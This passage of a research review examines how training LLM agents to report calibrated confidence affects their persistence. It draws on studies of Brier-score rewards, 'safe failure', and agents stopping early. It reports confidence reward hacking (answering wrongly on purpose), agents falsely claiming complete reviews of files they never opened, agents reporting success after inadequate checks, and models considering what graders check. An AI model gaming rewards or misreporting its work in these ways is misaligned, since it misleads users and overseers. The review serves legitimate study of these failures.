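|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.419 | 47.5% | 0.689 |
| Control | 18.8% | 0.429 | 47.4% | 0.708 |
| Brier, near the middle | 19.4% | 0.115 | 16.1% | 0.761 |
| Balanced Brier, near the middle | 19.7% | 0.114 | 16.3% | 0.765 |
| Brier, spread out | 18.9% | 0.054 | 8.5% | 0.790 |
| Balanced Brier, spread out | 20.3% | 0.053 | 8.2% | 0.737 |

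These results are the best evidence that an agent can learn to be less confident without getting worse at its task. Average confidence fell by two thirds or more, while the success rate stayed between 18.9% and 20.3%. The control, which was trained the same way but without the confidence reward, had a success rate of 18.8%, so the reward did not lower the agents' success rate.

Hathidara points out that much of the improvement in ECE was easy to achieve. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful runs, so an agent that always reported 6% would have had an ECE near zero. Discrimination also improved, but less. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

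The agents mainly learned to recognize difficult tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent reported exactly 50% after its first action every time. After training, first-step reports gave some indication of which tasks would succeed, and their AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But when Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, the trained agents were no better at telling a successful attempt from a failing one. An agent that used these reports to decide when to quit would therefore skip hard tasks more often than it cut short failing attempts.

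In a second environment, the text-adventure games of TextWorld, the agent's success rate rose more clearly, from 14.6% to 26.2%, after training with the ordinary Brier score. The training also rewarded success, so the rise can't be attributed to the confidence reward, but it shows that an agent can learn to succeed more often and to report its chances at the same time. On ALFWorld, a larger 14B agent's success rate rose from 36.9% to 38.1%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the 7B agent succeeded in only 0.9% of runs before training and 1.6% after, too few to learn much from.

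The ALFWorld comparison could have missed a modest loss. Each version of the reward had a single training run, so chance differences between runs could hide or mimic an effect. The test used 128 tasks, of which the untrained agent ever solved only 38, so a drop of a few percentage points would have been hard to detect. Hathidara also chose a favorable set of 45 training tasks, on which the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A developer training on long tasks would probably include many that the agent never completes.

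### Why unchanged success is not unchanged persistence

The experiment also gave the agents little opportunity to quit. The prompt required exactly one action per turn, for up to 30 steps, from a list that did not include giving up. An agent that would otherwise have quit could only have taken unproductive actions, such as opening the same cupboards again. The unchanged success rate therefore doesn't show whether the agents would have kept working if they had been able to stop.

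Hathidara does not report steps per run, but the published rates allow a rough estimate. The untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of runs, and those runs contributed 5.7% of all steps, so successful runs must have been about a quarter as long as failed ones. If failed runs lasted the full 30 steps, successful ones took about seven.

Across all six agents in the table, successful runs contributed between 4.6% and 5.7% of steps, so they were roughly a fifth to a quarter as long as failed runs. Training therefore did not make failed runs much shorter relative to successful ones. The rules of the experiment would produce this result anyway, and a failed run of 30 serious attempts would be as long as one of 30 useless actions.

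Success rates are an especially poor measure of persistence when most runs fail. About four in five ALFWorld runs failed both before and after training. If the agents had tried fewer approaches in runs that were going to fail anyway, the success rate would not have changed. It also would not show a change in retrying, which the prompt discouraged by telling the agents not to repeat actions that had not helped.

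### When predictable failure pays

RLCR and Hathidara's method both reward success as well as accurate reports. Rewarding only the reports creates an incentive to fail. Suppose an agent's reward is 1 minus the Brier score, and it reports its true chance of success. If that chance is p, its expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p).

An agent with a 30% chance of success expects a reward of 0.79, while one with a 5% chance expects 0.95, because its failure is easier to predict. An agent that could raise its chance from 5% to 30% by working another hour would therefore get a higher expected reward by submitting its poor work now. The expected reward is lowest at a 50% chance and rises again above that, so continuing still increases it if success becomes nearly certain. On long tasks, though, more work often turns a probable failure into an uncertain result, which lowers the expected reward.

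Che and colleagues calculate how large a reward for success must be to remove this incentive. If each success earns an extra α points, the expected reward becomes

αp + 1 − p(1 − p),

and each small increase in p raises it at a rate of α − 1 + 2p. With α = 0, the rate is negative whenever p is below one half. With α = 1, as in RLCR, it is positive except at p = 0, where it is zero. With any α above 1, raising the chance of success always pays.

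| Points for success (α) | Expected reward at a 5% chance | Expected reward at a 30% chance | Gain from raising 5% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.79 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.09 | +0.09 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.39 | +0.34 |

This incentive leads models to answer wrongly on purpose so that their low confidence turns out to be accurate, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking. Abstaining also counts if the grader marks an abstention as a wrong answer. In their experiments, models did this selectively on ordinary datasets when the reward allowed it, and resisted it when the reward did not. They also prove that, for a reward to be safe, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest possible confidence. RLCR only just meets this requirement, since both earn 0.

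An incentive this weak may not be enough in practice. Under RLCR, an agent that raises its chance of success from zero to 5% increases its expected reward by 0.0025. With a reward for success alone, the increase would be 0.05, which is 20 times as much. The difference matters most on hard tasks, where an agent may need many small improvements before it succeeds.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the RLCR reward can fail in this way when agents use tools. They had first found that agents trained to use a search engine became more confident in their wrong answers, which they attribute to search results that look relevant whether or not they answer the question. Agents that could run code became less confident in their wrong answers, probably because code produces visible errors.

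The researchers then trained three small models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns and to state a confidence with each answer, an approach they call Calibration Agentic RL (CAR). They tested each model on three sets of questions. With the RLCR reward, accuracy fell in eight of the nine comparisons, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-3B on NaturalQuestions, from 43.1% to 22.3%.

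That model's confidence reports were excellent by the usual measures, with ECE falling from 0.528 to 0.091 and AUROC rising from 0.60 to 0.94. But the agent had become easier to predict partly because it failed more often. Xuan and colleagues call this loophole "safe failure", because an agent that answers wrongly with zero confidence loses nothing. Safe failure is close to quitting, but the main results omit the number of searches, so they don't show whether the agents also searched less.

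Their solution, the margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR), gives a correct answer a reward of at least 1, even at zero confidence, and a wrong answer at most 0. With MSCR, accuracy in the nine comparisons ranged from 0.7 percentage points below that of ordinary search training to 8.2 above it. Accuracy also held up when the agents used a live web search. But calibration was poorer. Qwen2.5-3B answered 45.5% of NaturalQuestions correctly, but its ECE was 0.303, more than three times as high as with the RLCR reward.

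These results agree with the calculation by Che and colleagues. If MSCR uses the same constant, β, for correct and wrong answers, it is equivalent to an α of (1 + β)/β, which is always above 1. Xuan and colleagues also reduced the Brier term to a third of its weight, which is equivalent to an α of 3. Accuracy then stayed within about two points of ordinary training or rose above it.

The calculation does not explain why RLCR worked for Damani and colleagues. Their model started at 39.7% accuracy on HotpotQA, so it was not clearly stronger than the agents that failed. Xuan and colleagues suggest that when the rewards for right and wrong answers overlap, the result depends on the training data.

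The same calculation reveals a risk in Hathidara's experiment. With α = 1, the reward for a success exceeds the reward for a failure by twice the reported confidence. That difference is 0.95 at the untrained agent's average confidence of 47.5%, but only 0.17 at one trained agent's average of 8.5%. As the agent learned to expect failure, its reward for avoiding failure therefore shrank by more than four fifths. Its success rate did not fall during the 120 rounds of training, but it could in a longer run.

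### A larger reward for being right

Che and colleagues trained models with α = 2 on the same mixture of hard and easy questions that had caused abstention to collapse, and required them to answer every question. A small added component read the model's internal state after the question and produced a confidence. The researchers compared this confidence with a threshold of 82% only during testing.

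Confidence and accuracy rose together. In three training runs of a 1.5B model, coverage, the share of easy questions that cleared the threshold, rose from 47% to 78–81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run of a 7B model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

The contrast with the abstention reward supports training a model to report its confidence instead of refusing to answer, but it does not fully test what an agent would do. The added component produced the confidence, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn this way to state doubts in its own words. The model also gave a single response to each question, so it had no chance to gather more evidence or to decide that gathering more was not worthwhile.

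### What happened to effort

The number of tokens a model writes before answering is the closest available measure of how much work it does after confidence training, though an imperfect one, since a longer answer may be padding. Damani and colleagues report that on HotpotQA, RLCR answers averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the model trained only on correctness.

Most of the difference came from the written analysis of uncertainty, which the model produces after it has answered. When told to leave this out, the RLCR model averaged 113 tokens per response, and its accuracy was 61.7%, almost the same as before. On the other sets of questions, it averaged 179 tokens without the analysis, compared with 142 for the correctness-only model. The part of the response that solves the problem did not get noticeably shorter, and the few extra tokens partly reflect the confidence statement.

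Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, isolated the effect of learning to report confidence. They had each model answer every GSM8K training problem ten times and used the share of correct answers as the target confidence. They then fine-tuned the model on the confidence statement alone. This did not reward correct answers or directly train the reasoning, but the models wrote more and answered more accurately in all six comparisons, including on two kinds of test they had not trained on.

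| Test | Model | Average tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.2-3B | 227 → 289 | 68.7% → 71.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 250 → 292 | 67.9% → 69.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Llama-3.2-3B | 417 → 559 | 41.2% → 56.6% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 445 → 478 | 55.0% → 56.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Llama-3.2-3B | 211 → 293 | 65.4% → 69.5% |
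| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 106 → 115 | 52.1% → 56.8% |

The model did the extra work mostly on problems where it was unsure. On GSM8K, the Llama model checked its own work in 20% of responses, up from under 1.5% before training, with phrases such as "let me double-check". Its responses were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's when its confidence was lowest, but they could be shorter when it was confident. It solved one easy problem in 92 tokens instead of 145. Harder problems need longer answers anyway, so doubt explains only part of the fivefold difference.

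A control experiment suggests that the model worked longer because it was trained on accurate information about its own success. When Jang and colleagues replaced the target confidences with random ones, the Llama model's responses were 49 tokens shorter than with the correct targets. This removed about four fifths of the increase in length from training and most of the gain in accuracy. Learning to add a number to each answer therefore did little to change the work unless the number reflected how often the model succeeded.

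This result contradicts the strict version of the view that training can change a model's stated confidence without changing its work. The same weights produce both, so training one can affect the other. But the change was toward persistence, since the models responded to doubt by checking their work. The training did not reward abstaining, and each problem still required an answer.

Confidence training can also make a model worse at its task. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried a similar method on Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered test. The first attempt failed because a filter had left almost only high-confidence examples, so the model could not learn to express low confidence. A second version, trained on all 2,000 examples, learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But it reported only 5% or 95% confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA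 quiz questions fell by 7.5 percentage points.

It also matters when the model states its confidence. When Jang and colleagues had the model do this before reasoning instead of after answering, its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. The drop was sharp unless they also penalized the model for changing how it originally reasoned. They suggest that learning to express uncertainty had made the model worse at solving the problem.

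An agent on a long task cannot simply wait until the work is done to report its confidence. If it reports at every step, each report except the last comes before more work. If the harness keeps those reports in the agent's record of the run, the agent will read its own earlier estimate, such as "10%", before choosing what to do next. The single-question experiments suggest that this could lead to more checking or to worse work, depending on how the model was trained.

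## The view that agents stop early because they are too sure

A third view is that agents mostly quit long tasks early because they doubt too little, whereas the first two views treat doubt as the possible cause. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished has no reason to go on, so training it to judge its work more accurately should make its runs longer.

Agents often end runs with work undone and report that they have finished. It is less clear whether they believe those reports. Some evidence points to honest mistakes, which better calibration could correct, while other evidence points to training that rewarded looking finished, which better calibration would not fix. None of the studies below trained an agent's calibration and then measured how much of a task it completed.

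### How overconfidence can end a run

In much agent software, the model decides when a run is over. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, the loop repeats until the model writes a response with no tool calls, according to documentation quoted in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which surveyed agent frameworks. A message announcing that the job is done therefore ends the run, even if it is false.

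A small calculation shows when overconfidence matters. Suppose that a correct result is worth 100 and another round of checking costs 10. If the result is faulty, the round finds and repairs the fault half the time. An agent that puts the chance of being right at p expects the round to be worth

50(1 − p),

so it should check whenever p is below 80%. An agent that is 95% sure expects to gain 2.5 and submits. If the true chance is 22%, the round was worth 39, and the agent stopped too early. But an agent that says 70% when the truth is 30% would check in either case, so its overconfidence does no harm here.

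### Agents' estimates of their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured how far off such estimates are. They had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that usually span several files. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch. In another version, the prompt told the agent to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

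| Model | Actual success | Estimate before starting | Estimate from reviewing the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average in the table is too high. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

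During the run, however, confidence fell. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, the average dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Claude's 17% was below its actual success rate, yet when the same model reviewed the finished patch, its average estimate was 61%. The patches' plausible appearance seems to have raised the reviewers' estimates. The drop in confidence during the run was also a poor guide to the outcome, since it was about as large in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

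Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their confidence by 12 to 15 percentage points. In one case, a reviewer gave 85% to a one-line fix that added a field to a list. The reviewer asked to look for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the output and gave 25%, and the patch did fail. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell further on failed patches than on good ones, although the samples were too small to establish the difference. For GPT, it fell by the same amount on both, so the new wording made the model less confident without making it better at spotting failures.

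The bug hunters also worked longer, taking 23.4 steps per patch compared with 12.7. This fits the idea that less confident agents check more, but the instruction to look for bugs could have caused both the lower confidence and the extra steps. Kaddour and colleagues did not train the models, and the estimates did not affect when the original agents stopped.

### Checks that test the wrong thing

Records of failed runs show agents stopping after a check that seemed to succeed. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research paper, its code and a fresh cloud machine, and asked them to get the code running. A hidden test then ran one of the paper's experiments. Five models failed 181 of 255 attempts. The agent ended the run itself in 102 of those failures, and in 60 of the 102 it reported success.

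One task involved AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the central library, tested it on a toy model, saw the test pass and reported success. The paper's experiment needed further software that the toy test never used, so the hidden test crashed. Wang and colleagues call this self-validation drift, because the agent checks something easier than the task requires. In all 32 failed runs that GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended themselves, the agent followed this pattern, running a meaningful check and then falsely reporting success.

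Other studies describe similar mistakes. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 command-line tasks that an agent running on the Kimi K3 model had failed. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, each time stating that it had verified all the requirements. It had noticed a discrepancy in only three of those, and it blamed the discrepancy on something other than its own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again. The user's search page still requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect.

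These cases best fit the third view. The agents tested their work, but the tests gave misleading results. A better-calibrated agent might have given its toy test less weight and tried the real experiment.

The two weakest models in DeployBench, GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok-4.20, behaved differently. Of the 70 failed runs they ended themselves, they reported success in only 28 and partial success in 32. The partial reports were nearly always accurate, since only one of the 33 runs that ended with such a report passed the hidden test. GPT-5.4-Mini's failed runs lasted 5.8 minutes on average, although the time limits ranged from 10 to 60 minutes. An agent that stops with time left, knowing its work is incomplete, has no false belief for calibration to correct.

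### Reviews of files that agents never opened

OverclaimBench measures a simpler kind of unfinished work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief, including what they had covered. The five tasks were a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on releasing payment software, a check of 240 mathematical proofs and a plan based on 519 documents from a software team's backlog. The study covered twelve models, most with 20 runs per task, for 1,140 runs in total.

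The researchers counted a file as read if a single line found only in that file reached the agent or one of its helpers. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs. All the files fitted into each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and every run ended on its own.

In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent misled the user about what it had covered. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full.

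The researchers had planted defects in the collections, and agents that left files unread missed more of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was partial.

It is hard to explain all of these claims as honest mistakes. An agent's context contains a record of the files it has opened, so the agent has the information to describe its coverage accurately. Yet agents falsely claimed a complete review about as often when they had seen under 10% of the material as when they had seen almost all of it. If their claims followed the record, agents that had read very little would rarely claim to have read everything. Some agents did keep track. In one run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240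 line by line and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap, but it still stopped.

A second experiment shows that agents can do more of the work without reporting it more honestly. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models again, either requiring or forbidding them to hand parts of the review to subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Follow-through improved because the agents organized the work differently, without any training in calibration.

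### A false belief or a reward for looking finished

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could produce false claims of completion. Graders may reward a convincing report because they cannot tell it from finished work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they said they had done. A model could then have learned to claim completion instead of achieving it, and the difference would appear only on tedious work. The study did not test either explanation.

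Accurate beliefs about how much work is left do not keep an agent working if graders reward convincing reports. Suppose that a grader gives 100 points for a report of finished work, but catches 30% of false reports and gives those nothing. Finishing the work would also earn 100 points, but the agent would lose 40 for the extra work, perhaps through a penalty on length. Falsely claiming to be finished then earns 70 points on average and finishing earns 60, so an agent that knows exactly how much is left would still do better to stop and lie. If the grader caught half of the false reports, the false claim would earn only 50 and finishing would be the better choice. The remedy here is a grader that checks the work, or a separate reward for honest reporting.

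According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors the company found in coding work. Admitting that a task is impossible may be a different habit from admitting that one has skipped part of a long but feasible task.

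Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has evidence that the model left work unfinished and that it reported things that differed from what it believed. External users who tried the model before release complained of "doing less than was asked", such as not investigating a request enough or not fully completing it. They also reported overconfident claims that the model later retracted. Internal users noticed over-persistence as well, with the model repeatedly checking answers it had already verified. These user reports are informal and don't include rates.

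The company also used automated summaries to inspect more than a million of the model's training transcripts. It found what it calls "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. The company also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, it found signs that the model was thinking about what a grader would or would not check. In the system card for another model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when its instructions asked it to.

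Developers' tests of overconfidence do not necessarily measure persistence. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 had to read the documentation of an unfamiliar command-line tool before running a command, and it scored close to the maximum. In another, it had to investigate a failing job without taking a healthy machine out of service, and it got every case right. But the correct decision was always to leave the machine alone, so a model can do well by being hesitant. Anthropic says this is why an older model, Opus 4.7, scored higher than Mythos 5. On OverclaimBench, where a good result required more reading, Opus 5 left files unread in 61 of 100 reviews.

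### Correcting the agent from outside

If agents stopped only because they wrongly thought they were finished, software that checked their progress could fix the problem by preventing them from stopping early. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on PushBench, a benchmark that tests whether an agent continues until a checker has confirmed a requested number of items.

In one set of tasks, the agent had to find 10 to 100 files or other items in the code of three Python projects. In another, it had to complete 3 to 20 small pieces of work, such as correcting a file's metadata, and each piece counted only after it passed a check. The researchers ran three GPT models in two agent programs, with three kinds of harness. The standard harness let the agent stop whenever it chose. A second harness prevented the agent from stopping until the checker had confirmed the full number.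 A third also kept track of progress. For example, it filtered out items the agent had already submitted, moved repeated searches to the next page of results and directed the agent back to unfinished work.

| Harness | Success at finding items (216 runs) | Success at small pieces of work (144 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.9% | 0% |
| Blocks early stopping | 25.5% | 0% |
| Blocks early stopping and tracks progress | 72.7% | 34.7% |

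Blocking early stops helped little. On the small tasks, all 144 runs with the blocking harness used up their budgets without finishing. The agents kept going, but they spent much of their effort on repeated searches, inspections that led nowhere and items they had already submitted. Tracking progress helped much more, though some of that gain came from the harness doing part of the agent's work, since it also stored items the agent had seen and could submit.

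The way these runs ended also counts against overconfidence as the main cause of early stopping. Cai and colleagues distinguish false completions, in which the agent claims to have finished, from other early endings, in which it asks the user something or stops without such a claim. Across 288 runs on the small pieces of work with the standard harness, including runs by agents with added memory, the agent ended 110 early. Only 8 of those 110 involved a false claim of completion, though an agent might believe it has finished without saying so.

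Stronger commercial agents had trouble with large targets too. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each completed seven of nine tasks that asked for 50 items, but only three of nine that asked for 100. Both could check the confirmed count at any time and had instructions to continue until it reached the target. Adding a checklist of things to track did not change either agent's success rate.

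### Why better calibration might not lengthen the right runs

Even when an agent stops early because of a false belief, it cannot learn from calibration alone which results need more work. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction made GPT's estimates almost perfectly calibrated on average, reducing the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction could not improve discrimination, and the AUROC was only 0.58, not far above guessing. With no discrimination at all, the corrected agent would report 35% for every patch. Using the earlier numbers, it would check every patch again, including the third that were already right. If a round of checking cost 40 instead of 10, it would check none of them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard group suggests that discrimination has improved little because developers have not yet trained for it.

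Overconfidence can also make runs longer, when an agent is too sure that it will succeed if it keeps trying. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied coding tasks that agents could not complete without outside help. In 98.6% of runs the agent had gathered enough evidence to show this, yet in 33.5% it continued until the budget ran out. Better calibration could shorten such runs if the agent acts on what it believes, but some search agents keep querying after judging their results useless. A training method that corrected overconfidence about both having finished and being able to succeed could therefore leave average run length unchanged, while moving effort from hopeless tasks to ones that agents would have left unfinished.

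## Does a model's confidence control when it stops?

More accurate confidence can change how long an agent works only if the agent acts on it. If low confidence makes agents stop, training that lowers their confidence should shorten their runs. Otherwise, an agent could learn to report a 10% chance of success and keep working as before.

The evidence is mixed. On single factual questions, changing a model's internal confidence changed how often it abstained. On a task with several steps, search agents detected that their search tool was returning nothing useful but kept using it. Neither experiment trained models to express uncertainty, so applying these results to such training is an inference.

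### Abstaining on single questions

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four models on 1,000 factual questions. In Phase 1, the model had to choose one of four answers to each question. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the chosen answer, after using other questions to rescale these probabilities to match its success rate. In a separate prompt, they also asked the model to state its confidence.

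In Phase 2, they added abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt recommended caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Each 10-point drop in its Phase 1 confidence raised the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did, but left much of the variation unexplained.

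The researchers divide the decision into two parts. The model forms a confidence C, and a threshold T determines how much confidence it needs to answer. The chance of abstaining is

σ((T − C)/τ),

where σ is the S-shaped function introduced earlier and τ sets how gradual the change is around the threshold. For GPT-4o, they put T at about 77% and τ at about 20 points. By this formula, the model abstains half the time when its confidence is 77%, 73% of the time at 57%, and 27% of the time at 97%. The estimate of T is uncertain, since the coefficients they publish for confidence alone imply 56%. For Gemma 3 27B, the threshold was about 38%. At a confidence of 50%, GPT-4o would therefore probably abstain and Gemma would probably answer.

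Lowering C by 20 points has the same effect on the formula as raising T by 20 points, so a developer who sees a trained model abstain more often cannot tell from that alone which of the two has changed. If training raised only the threshold, the model could give up more often while its confidence reports stayed accurate.

In Phase 3, the researchers tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. They steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a vector to its internal activations. They built the vector by subtracting the model's average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of 500 other questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

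Lowering the model's confidence made it give up on many questions it could have answered. The model answered 33.5% of questions under the strongest low-confidence steering and 93% under the strongest high-confidence steering. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% in the first case and 53.7% in the second, so about half of the extra answers were correct.

A statistical breakdown attributed 67% of the steering effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the threshold, but the two are less cleanly separated than these figures imply. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to abstaining. The steering vector could therefore have acted directly on the model's inclination to abstain. The breakdown's measure of confidence also includes the probability of the abstain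 option, which largely determines whether the model abstains.

In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions it would answer. An instruction can therefore change how much confidence a model requires. But GPT-4o was more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even with a threshold of only 46%. Gemma 3 largely ignored the original wording, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the most effective one.

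### What a stated confidence tracks

Most of these results use confidence taken from output probabilities, whereas training a model to express uncertainty changes the confidence it states. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what stated confidence reflects. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

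Models' stated confidence predicted whether they would keep or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across eight models and four sets of questions, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision to keep or withhold. With a gap of that size, for example, a model whose confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one 60% of the time would rank an answer it keeps above one it withholds 76% of the time. Confidence taken from output probabilities had no such gap on average.

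The gap could arise simply because a model keeps every answer whose stated confidence passes a threshold. Stated confidence would then predict the decision very well, even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the output probabilities could account for. In four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49).

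Kumaran found a similar result in Gemma 4 31B's internal activations, recorded just after the model answered and before it saw any option to abstain. A simple classifier using these activations could predict whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Steering the model along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained.

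Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence partly reflects how ready it is to commit to its answer. If training lowers stated confidence by changing the internal state behind both the report and the decision to answer, the model should also abstain more, but if training changes only how the model puts that state into words, the decision can stay the same. No one has tested which happens. Hathidara's household agents became much less confident without succeeding less often, but they had no option to quit, so their results can't show which happened.

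### Search agents that keep using a failed tool

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested an agent on a task that was closer to a long one, though still short. The agent had up to eight actions to answer a question that required combining facts from two paragraphs. It could search a collection of ten paragraphs, look up a keyword or finish by giving an answer. The researchers made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions.

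The tool never failed in one version, failed throughout in some, recovered after one, two or three failures in others, and began to fail at the third result in another. An agent that gave up at the first bad result would miss answers it could have found, and one that never gave up would waste its whole budget when the tool stayed broken.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful, so the question could not affect the original run. Every agent whose judgments they recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292, Claude Haiku 4.5 1 of 284, and Qwen3-32B 19 of 284. The others mostly ran out of actions.

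The models would often have done better by stopping to answer. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 questions right using information it already had. The three smallest open models succeeded 15–17% of the time when they answered after five useless results, compared with at most 7% when they continued.

The agents might have kept searching because they expected the tool to recover. To check this, the researchers asked three of them to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Even when they reported a better chance from answering immediately, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 5% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 11%. This is the most direct evidence here that an agent's stated confidence need not determine when it stops.

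The pattern also held with harder failures, where the replacement paragraphs were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. The four open models recognized 76–97% of these results as useless, and after five in a row they answered 2–23% of the questions. The experiments did not test other ways real tools can fail, such as returning partial or outdated results.

### Telling evidence from a deadline

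An agent that stops late in a run may be responding to a series of bad results or running out of actions. To distinguish these, the researchers compared runs with different histories at the same step. For example, two runs might each have received four results, with the agent judging all four useless in one run and only the second useful in the other. Both runs have used the same number of actions and have the same number left.

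An agent that stops at a fixed step or at the deadline is equally likely to answer in both runs. An agent that stops because useless results have accumulated is more likely to answer in the run where all four were useless. The researchers call the difference between the two probabilities the time-matched contrast. They calculated it after three to six results and left out the final action, when any agent has to answer or fail.

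Comparing long and short series of failures would be misleading unless they were matched by step, because when a tool fails from the start, a long series can occur only late in the run. In a simulation, an agent that ignored its results and always stopped at its sixth action scored +0.50 on the unmatched comparison and zero on the matched one. An agent that stopped after five useless results scored +0.44 unmatched and +0.38 matched.

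A negative contrast means that the agent answers more often when it has an earlier useful result. This can be sensible, since that result may contain the answer, so the researchers estimated the effect of useless results separately. For the three smallest models, each additional useless result in a row lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points. These models' failure to stop was therefore not just a side effect of answering when they had found something useful.

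### Instructions that move the stopping point

The researchers then tried telling the agents that they could answer from their own knowledge, telling them how many actions they had left, describing a stopping rule, or setting a price for each search. When they gave the number of actions left, they also said that an unanswered question counted as wrong. In another version, each agent saw a running count of its useless results. Finally, the researchers had the harness enforce the stopping rule, so that after five useless results in a row, the only action left to the agent was to answer.

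| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added information | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
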